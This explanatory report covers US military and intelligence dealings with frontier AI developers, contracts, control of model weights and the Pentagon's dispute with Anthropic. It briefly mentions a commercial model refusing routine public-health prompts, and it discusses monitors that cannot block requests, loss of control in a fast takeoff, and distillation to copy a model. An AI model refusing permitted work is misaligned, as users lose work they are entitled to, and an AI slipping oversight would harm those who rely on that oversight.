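# How Military and Intelligence Agencies Work with Frontier AI Developers, and Who Controls What

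## The agencies, the companies and what there is to control

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, analyse documents and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known American examples, and Meta, Microsoft and xAI also train large models. Military and intelligence agencies buy these companies' models, test them for dangerous abilities, help to protect the companies from foreign spies, and plan for crises that the models might cause, but they do not own the technology. Vinh Nguyen was the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own secret systems. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, which he wrote with Horowitz, describes the United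 States as a very large customer for something it did not design, cannot replicate and cannot easily give up.

### What the companies own

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly has the model predict what comes next in huge amounts of text and other data, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Anyone with a copy of the finished file and the computers to run it can use the model without the developer's help or permission. The leading American developers therefore keep their best weights secret and sell access through a service that takes customers' requests and returns only the answers. A developer can also publish its weights, after which nobody can recall the copies.

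Training also takes researchers who know which methods work and data centres full of specialised chips, which often belong to a cloud company rather than the developer. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, calls the things most worth guarding "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use a model. Under current methods, these always include the model's weights and sometimes include training data and code. General know-how, which researchers take with them to their next employer, fits the definition rather poorly.

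A rival can also get much of a model's ability without access to the file. In distillation, the rival sends the model a great many questions and trains a new model on the answers. The rival does not need to break in, and may even have paid for the service. So a developer that wants to keep its lead has to monitor how customers use its model as well as secure its servers.

In the two earlier cases of dangerous technology most often compared with AI, nuclear weapons and codebreaking, governments owned the technology. The US Army ran the project that built the first atomic bombs, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made the government the owner of the country's fissile material. Private firms such as DuPont built and ran some of the plants, but as contractors, and they never owned the bombs. The British Post Office, then a government department, built the Colossus machines that attacked German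 teleprinter ciphers in the Second World War, and Britain kept them secret for about thirty years. NSM-25 draws the same contrast with other examples: national security institutions pioneered radar, satellite positioning and nuclear propulsion, whereas the recent shift in AI "has occurred mostly outside of Government". A state that owned the bomb also decided who built it, who kept it and who could use it, but no single party makes all of those decisions for AI.

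### AGI, superintelligence and a federal change of name

Some of the agencies' planning concerns models that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be an AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people. A superintelligence would be far better than the best people at nearly all of it. A fast takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger within months or less. People who expect one usually reason that AI would speed up AI research, with each model helping to design a better one faster. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over such a process if nothing constrained it. Part of the problem for agencies is timing, because presidential memoranda on AI routinely give departments 90 or 120 days to write a policy, and a fast takeoff could happen within that time.

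The vocabulary became harder to follow in September 2026, when President Trump ordered every executive agency to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term the old legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including email spam filters. Many agencies now use both terms, sometimes on the same page. Outside the federal government, "superintelligence" still has its older, much more demanding meaning, but a federal document about "Super Intelligence" may well concern software already on sale.

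### The government bodies

The largest buyer is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is responsible for getting AI into use across the armed forces. The office's chief, Cameron Stanley, came from Amazon's cloud business, according to its *Leadership* page. The office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence until 2025, when the Pentagon moved it under the official in charge of research and engineering. Some analysts warned that this would sideline it. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's senior managers, told Federal News Network in *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made it faster, but his position would have made it hard to say otherwise.

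The NSA works with the developers mainly through a centre it announced in September 2023 (Fortune, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*, 2023). A year later, the official in charge of the agency's work with industry told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was forming a small number of partnerships with "big frontier companies" to share what it knew about foreign states attacking or misusing AI. The centre, since renamed the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, covers the security of training data and models as well as the networks around them.

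The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the NSA and 17 other intelligence organisations. The present director, Jay Clayton, has also led a federal task force on AI since 4 October 2026, when Trump appointed him to the role. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026). The group answers to the President and his chief of staff. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that it focuses on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. That is an odd assignment for an intelligence chief, and it brings espionage, arms buying and consumer protection together in one group.

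The Energy Department is involved because it looks after the country's nuclear warheads and runs national laboratories with very large computers. It can test whether a model gives useful help to someone building a nuclear or radiological weapon, which requires secrets no AI company may see. It also runs the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science. Officials first met industry about the programme in December 2025, and 24 technology companies attended, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025).

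The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the only one of these bodies that is entirely civilian. It began as the AI Safety Institute. It leads the government's unclassified tests of commercial models for risks such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these agreements in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since joined them. CAISI also examines foreign models, including GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. Its official web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now uses a longer name, but the older one is still commonly used.

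Much of this division of labour goes back to NSM-25, which President Biden issued on 24 October 2024. It made the civilian institute the developers' main contact for testing, directed the NSA and the Energy Department to build classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks, and called for a framework that would list the uses of AI forbidden to national security agencies. On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which prioritises rapid adoption and contains the no-disable rule, under which no company may be able to block, degrade or secretly change an AI system that the military depends on. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissed the new text's assurances about civil liberties as lip service. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon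 official writing alongside Nguyen, found more continuity than change, since both memoranda keep human commanders responsible for what AI does. Horowitz seems right about the commanders, but EPIC's claim that guardrails were removed also has some support. Trump rescinded the guidance associated with NSM-25, which appears to include the list of forbidden uses, and gave officials 90 days to write a new policy.

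### Customer, protector, examiner, authority

An agency may deal with a developer as a customer, negotiating price and terms. It may act as a protector, warning the developer about foreign hackers and helping to keep them out. It may also act as an examiner, trying to find out what a model can do before somebody else does. In a crisis, the government may give the developer orders instead of making requests, using whatever emergency law is available.

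It matters which of these an agency is doing, because a company will reasonably tell a protector things it would keep from a customer. NSM-25 recognised part of this difficulty. It assigned the civilian institute to test models for dangers to the public, and required an agency that wanted a model for its own national security work to judge the model's fitness separately. The NSA, however, uses, defends and tests AI models. A developer that shows the NSA's defenders the weak points in its network is showing them to an agency that also routinely breaks into foreign computers. There is still a good argument for this arrangement, because people who know how such break-ins happen are well suited to test and defend a model. CAISI does not spy or fight wars, so developers can be more comfortable giving it access, but its own evaluations are unclassified.

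### Control as seven decisions

"Who controls the model?" sounds like one question. In practice it covers at least seven:

1. Who trains the model, and so decides what it learns to do and to refuse?
2. Who holds the weights?
3. Who sees the model before release?
4. Who may stop a release?
5. Who sets the permitted uses?
6. Who can alter the model or switch it off?
7. Who answers for harm?

Different parties can control different parts of an AI system. Suppose that a company called Larkfield trains a model, Larkfield-3, in a data centre rented from a cloud company. Larkfield's managers choose the training data and decide what the model should refuse, such as requests for help in making nerve gas, without any agency's involvement. Their choice will last because the tendency to refuse is stored in the weights and is therefore present in every copy. When training ends, Larkfield owns the weights,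 but the cloud company has the machines that store them. A spy who copied the weights could run the model as well as either company could.

Before releasing Larkfield-3, Larkfield lets CAISI test the model, and the NSA runs its own classified test. The testers discover that the model can break into the software that runs water plants. Under NSM-25, the civilian institute's task was to give the developer its findings and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but its recommendations could not block a release. Larkfield's chief executive postpones the release by a month and adds filters, partly because the result worries her and partly because she hopes to sell to the Pentagon. Agencies with no legal power over a release can therefore still have a good deal of influence on it, though an outsider would struggle to say how much.

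Private auditors may also see the model. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed that independent auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Because the accord is voluntary, a real company like Larkfield would still decide whether to release its model.

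Next the Pentagon buys Larkfield-3. Larkfield's standard terms forbid its use in weapons that fire without a human decision. The Pentagon asks instead for an any-lawful-use term, a clause that lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, with no further limits from the supplier. Even if Larkfield agrees, someone still has to decide what is lawful. Nguyen lists four candidates (the company, the executive branch, the courts and Congress) but does not find that anyone has settled the question.

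Whether Larkfield can change the model or turn it off depends largely on where the model runs. Defense One (2026) points out that an agency's "access" to a model can mean use of a company-controlled service, a version inside a government environment, or access for security testing. If Pentagon staff use Larkfield's own service, Larkfield can replace the model overnight or shut out a user. If the model runs on a classified network, a government system cleared for secret information and kept apart from the public internet, Larkfield's engineers cannot reach it unless the Pentagon lets them in. The no-disable rule favours running the model on a classified network, or contract terms with the same effect. Even then, the Pentagon has only the version it obtained, and it will have to ask again for Larkfield-4 when that comes out.

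Finally, an officer uses Larkfield-3 to sort surveillance reports. The model mistakes a clinic for a weapons store, the officer's superiors accept the report, and an air strike destroys the clinic. Horowitz reads NSPM-11 as leaving responsibility with the commanders who relied on the system. Contract and liability law would still have to settle whether Larkfield owes anything to the victims or to the Pentagon, and whether it would matter if Larkfield had known of the fault or if the Pentagon had asked it to remove a safeguard.

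## Contracts that bring AI models into military and intelligence work

### How the companies dropped their bans

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google let its Maven contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it still forbade customers to develop weapons with its models. In June 2024 Anthropic made exceptions to its own rules so that selected agencies could use its model, Claude, to analyse foreign intelligence. Google withdrew its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and two of its senior executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI. These restrictions were company policies,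 so each company could change its own without outside approval.

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though the companies may receive much less. The CDAO (2025) wanted them to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a task of many steps with little supervision.

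The contracts stayed secret until Biddle (2026) published more than 400 heavily redacted pages in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. His news site, The Intercept, had obtained them through a lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in areas from logistics to "warfighting". All four agreements also required the Pentagon and the company to share information with each other. The companies were therefore doing more than selling subscriptions, because they were helping to work out how the armed forces would use their models.

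### How a model reaches a classified network

The best public account of the process is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The government did not dispute the technical facts in the ruling.

The supplier usually starts by preparing a separate version of the model, because commercial models refuse some requests that are routine in government. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Military users have had a separate version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. During the preparation stage, Anthropic controls everything about the model, including what it will refuse.

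Anthropic then provides the model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors, and a cloud company runs it on computers reserved for government work. The Pentagon assigns these computers an "impact level" based on how sensitive the information on them may be. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, and Claude received approval for both in June 2025. Level 6 covers secret information. Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

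The company needs a security clearance as well as the computers. Anthropic got a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Engineers with personal clearances can then work alongside military users and see some of what the model is doing, but they may not share classified details with colleagues who lack a clearance.

Before each new Claude model goes into service, the cloud provider and the Pentagon test it. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

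Many users reach the model through a contractor's software. Palantir, a data-analysis company, makes the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and combines intelligence reports, images and maps on one screen. Palantir's software sends the user's request and the relevant data to the model, then displays the answer, so Palantir's engineers have considerable influence over what data the model receives and what it can do. Anthropic cannot see the prompts. A monitor in Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

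A deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it off. To update it or correct a fault, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which then goes through the tests again. A supplier in this position has almost all of its influence over a model during training.

OpenAI negotiated more continuing control, judging by the excerpts it published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It runs a "safety stack", a set of checks around the model, and can update the classifiers that flag forbidden requests. It supplies the model only through the cloud, and its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers work with the Pentagon. OpenAI expects this to let it verify for itself that the Pentagon is keeping to the limits. The no-disable rule, which Trump introduced three months later, makes that less certain, because a new filter that blocked military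 requests might well count as a material change to the system, which would need the government's approval.

### The any-lawful-use directive and the agreements of 2026

In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in R Street's *Tech leader*. Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put any-lawful-use language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth also wanted benchmarks for models' "objectivity" within 90 days, which one critic told R Street was unrealistic. On 23 October, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that acquisition leaders had been sent a new memo on Trump's related demands for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI.

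Until early 2026, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, as Anthropic noted in its court complaint. Anthropic refused to drop two limits on Claude's use, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. xAI reached a deal in February for classified use of Grok. OpenAI followed on 27 February, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and Google followed in late April. On 1 May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies whose technology would go onto level 6 and 7 networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight were still settling the details of their contracts.

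Congress could not easily find out what the companies had signed. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth on 6 July to request the full text of all eight agreements and to ask whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies terms it had denied to Anthropic. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model (Warren, 2026).

In June, Trump made the use of several suppliers general policy. Section 4(a) of NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors. The White House wanted to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*,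 that if the Pentagon had only one supplier and it fell behind its rivals, the armed forces would be stuck with an inferior model.

The gap was still wide in September. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could achieve as much as four hours on government systems. The official complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI service, or to use it inside an email inbox. Other staff evidently could build agents, since the War Department had announced in May that users of the service had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. GenAI.mil had opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. According to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), ChatGPT arrived only on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing. Hegseth's strategy had called for new frontier models within 30 days of release.

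### Comparing the terms

OpenAI has published parts of its contract. The known details of Google's wording come from a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, which eWeek summarises in *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. xAI's terms are not public, although Fortune (2026) reports that xAI accepted language similar to Google's on "any lawful purpose". Anthropic's earlier terms are in the California court's findings.

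| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated limits | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, but no intentional domestic surveillance, and no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | "Not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Reportedly any lawful purpose |
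| Who interprets them | Anthropic wrote the policy, but could not see how the Pentagon applied it | No arbiter in the published clauses; several limits depend on law and Pentagon policy | Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions | Not public |
| Technical safeguards | Trained refusals; a monitor that could not block requests | Checks run by OpenAI; cloud only; cleared staff | Google must help to adjust its filters when the government asks | Not public |
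| Remedy for a breach | Contractual only | OpenAI may end the contract | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI's limit on weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and Warren points out that no American law forbids lethal autonomous weapons. The main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean that a person approves each shot. In June, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update that directive. OpenAI maintains that the laws and policies in force in February govern its contract even if they later change, but the published text is ambiguous. A sentence about testing cites the directive with its date, January 2023, but the sentence that limits weapons refers to Pentagon policy without a date. As a further safeguard, OpenAI supplies its model only through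 the cloud, so that nobody can install it on a drone. This makes the model harder to use in an autonomous weapon, though a weapon with a data link could in principle take instructions from a model in a distant data centre.

Google gave up more control over its safeguards than OpenAI did. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) notes that Google agreed to adjust its settings at the government's request, while OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards.

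The Pentagon seems to have wanted a similar concession from OpenAI. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document that the government had released. OpenAI said that the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the clause, but Biddle had requested only final documents, and this one was not marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then retracted that hours later. The final text remains in dispute, but the Pentagon did not deny having proposed the clause. A model trained to that standard would rarely refuse a forbidden request, so preventing forbidden uses would depend almost entirely on the written limits.

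### A test with bought location data

Several of these limits refer back to existing law, so they may add nothing to it. Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone-location records from a data broker and asks a model to list everyone who attended a protest in Chicago, with their home addresses. The purchase is realistic, since the Pentagon regularly acquires commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, as Warren notes.

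The law on such purchases is contested. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data that anyone could buy. Many privacy lawyers disagree, but suppose the Pentagon's lawyers take the agency's view.

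OpenAI's contract, as first published on 28 February, ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities", meaning the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws and orders. If the Pentagon's lawyers consider the Chicago search lawful, this clause does not stop it. If the search is illegal and OpenAI learns of it, the clause gives OpenAI a reason to end the contract. That has some value, because the protesters would probably never learn of the search and so could not sue.

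The language OpenAI added on 2 March goes further by prohibiting "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired data, so the Chicago search would appear to breach the contract even if it was legal. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's service without a new agreement. However, an analyst could still search the same records for a foreign agent and expose the movements of thousands of Americans, and the Pentagon could argue that it had not deliberately monitored any of them. The first new clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might use to argue that the clause prohibits only illegal surveillance.

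Google's reported terms would probably do less to prevent the search. It is unclear whether the words "without appropriate human oversight and control" apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. If they do, having an officer look over the list of protesters might be enough oversight. Anthropic's rule had no exception for human oversight, but a search covering one protest might not have counted as "mass" surveillance, and Anthropic would not have seen the search.

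### What the armed forces have done with the models

The government has confirmed that Claude was part of Maven, but has not confirmed exactly what it did there. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago", and that some users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. In a March memo that the California court quotes, he had complained that Anthropic's leaders questioned the use of their technology in "warfighting systems" during active operations.

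The details of the 2026 campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, come mostly from the press. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites The Washington Post for the claim that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days comes from Pentagon data. Neither number measures how many strikes began with a suggestion from Claude, because Maven contains other software and officers may have rejected some targets or found others by other means.

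Most military use is probably much more routine. The Pentagon counted 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil in its first five months and credited the service with cutting many tasks "from months to days". Warren objected that counting users and prompts does not show whether the work improved.

US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's hacking operations, is building systems that can switch between models from different companies. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, the command's chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said operators might even want an open-source Chinese model. He ruled out releasing a hacking tool with no human in the loop.

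### People with a foot in both camps

The contracts are easier to negotiate when the people on each side know one another. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. In August 2025 Anthropic set up an advisory council on national security whose members included Patrick Shanahan, a former acting secretary of defence.

Technology executives have also joined the military. In June 2025 the US Army made four of them lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. NSPM-11 orders officials to start work on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of specialists from outside government.

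The Army said it would keep the four officers away from projects that could benefit their companies. This addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but an executive who advises the Army to rely on commercial models instead of building its own still helps the whole industry, without being involved in any particular contract. However, the government does need advice from people who have built these systems, and most of those people work for companies that sell them.

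### The arguments over partnership

OpenAI argues that the US military needs strong models because its potential adversaries are adopting AI as well. Anthropic's chief executive agrees. The day he refused the Pentagon's terms, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. Safety is another argument for working closely together, because a developer knows where its model tends to fail, while a customer who buys the model without the developer's help may discover those failures during an operation.

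Many employees at the AI companies have doubts about this work. More than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter urging the company not to make its classified deal. About 70 OpenAI employees signed another, "We Will Not Be Divided", in support of Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware. Google made its deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Employees have less leverage than in 2018, because when one company turns the Pentagon down, its rivals now accept. They may still have some influence over individual projects. Google withdrew from a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. A company can decline a project like that much more easily than it can enforce limits on a general-purpose model after handing it over.

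Civil liberties groups and some researchers worry more about what the law permits. In March two American civil liberties organisations, the ACLU and CDT, asked a federal appeals court for permission to support Anthropic's case. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told Biddle that the July 2025 contracts have engineers "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contract papers support her claim that the two sides work closely together, but redactions make it hard to tell how much of that work concerns targeting.

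Other critics accept the partnership but think it is moving too fast. Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of old bureaucratic barriers, but they find that the Pentagon went from one frontier supplier on its most secret networks to eight without a matching increase in testers or lawyers. They cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which frontier models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. HalluLens dates from April 2025 and newer models may do better, but an officer under pressure could still accept a false coordinate because the rest of the report reads well. Buying from several companies protects the Pentagon if one of them falls behind or withdraws, but it also requires more testing, since each company's models fail in different ways and every replacement has to be tested again.

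## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

For about two years Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military on terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop both limits, and Anthropic refused. Within a week Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Hegseth had formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. That label is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it lets the Pentagon exclude the supplier. Two federal courts have since issued conflicting rulings on the label.

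### Two limits and an ultimatum

Most of what is known about the negotiations comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which had the two sides' emails and the Pentagon's internal memos. By January 2026 Anthropic had relaxed its rules for military customers considerably. They could, for example, use Claude in offensive cyber operations and for some kinds of intelligence collection. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two.

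Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued by email from December to March over the limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance, and exchanged draft clauses. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be very grave. He also thought AI had changed what was possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

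Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant the exception as a concession, but Michael described it as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say beyond the limits. Still, it is reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about an officer having to phone a software company during a missile attack.

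The dispute worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a military contractor about its use of Claude in an operation abroad. Michael wrote that the inquiry had made him doubt whether the company would keep its software running. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Nobody has established whether the executive was worried about the law, the morality of the raid or Claude's fitness for the job. Amodei told the Pentagon in February that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

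Both sides also argued in public. In a January essay Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and Hegseth said he would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, was there, and the government has not disputed her account. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that Claude was insecure. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

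### The orders of February and March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped an airline that carried soldiers from using Claude to answer its passengers' emails.

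Civilian agencies acted quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude the same day. The housing finance regulator also stopped using it, and the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear warheads sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

The Pentagon did the paperwork after the announcements. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated Monday 2 March, one working day later. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received two letters the next day, each relying on a different law, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains. Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

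In the removal order, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to take Anthropic's products off all systems and networks within 180 days and to extend the ban to contractors. The California court dates the order to 5 March, though Bot Mutiny gives 6 March. Counting from 5 March, the deadline was 1 September. Vincent reported in September that the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified work by October.

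### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's case begins with democratic accountability. Voters choose a president, the president appoints a defence secretary, and Congress can question them both, but nobody elected Anthropic. If each supplier refused to support certain lawful operations, commanders would have to plan around the objections of several companies. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

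Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the point more calmly. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty for the armed forces when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeals court, compared with 15 supporting Anthropic.

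This argument was most persuasive in early 2026, when Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, so one company's refusal could leave a gap. But Hegseth himself weakened it when he told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

Anthropic's best argument is that a seller may decide what it sells. A helicopter maker can decline to approve its aircraft for an altitude at which it has never flown them, and nobody would call that a veto over the air force. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons fits this argument because it rested on what Anthropic knew about Claude's failures. His objection to surveillance fits only partly, because it also depended on a judgment that American law was out of date. Companies have no special standing to make that judgment, though they can still decline to take part. The case of the Chicago protest and the purchased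 location data shows why a supplier might not consider "lawful" enough protection.

The two positions conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to make the change easier. The legal dispute was over what else the government could do to a supplier that refused its terms. According to an early analysis in Lawfare, Claude raised real concerns about the supplier's reliability from the government's point of view, but the designation exceeded what the law authorised.

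### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws with similar names and purposes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code applies to the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives similar powers to the heads of federal agencies. Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go straight to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, one level below the Supreme Court. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, which it did on 9 March.

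| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Court set the label aside, 27 August 2026 | Court upheld the exclusion by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

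### The California ruling

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 label while the case went on. She left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary means. She issued her final ruling on 27 August, based mainly on freedom of speech.

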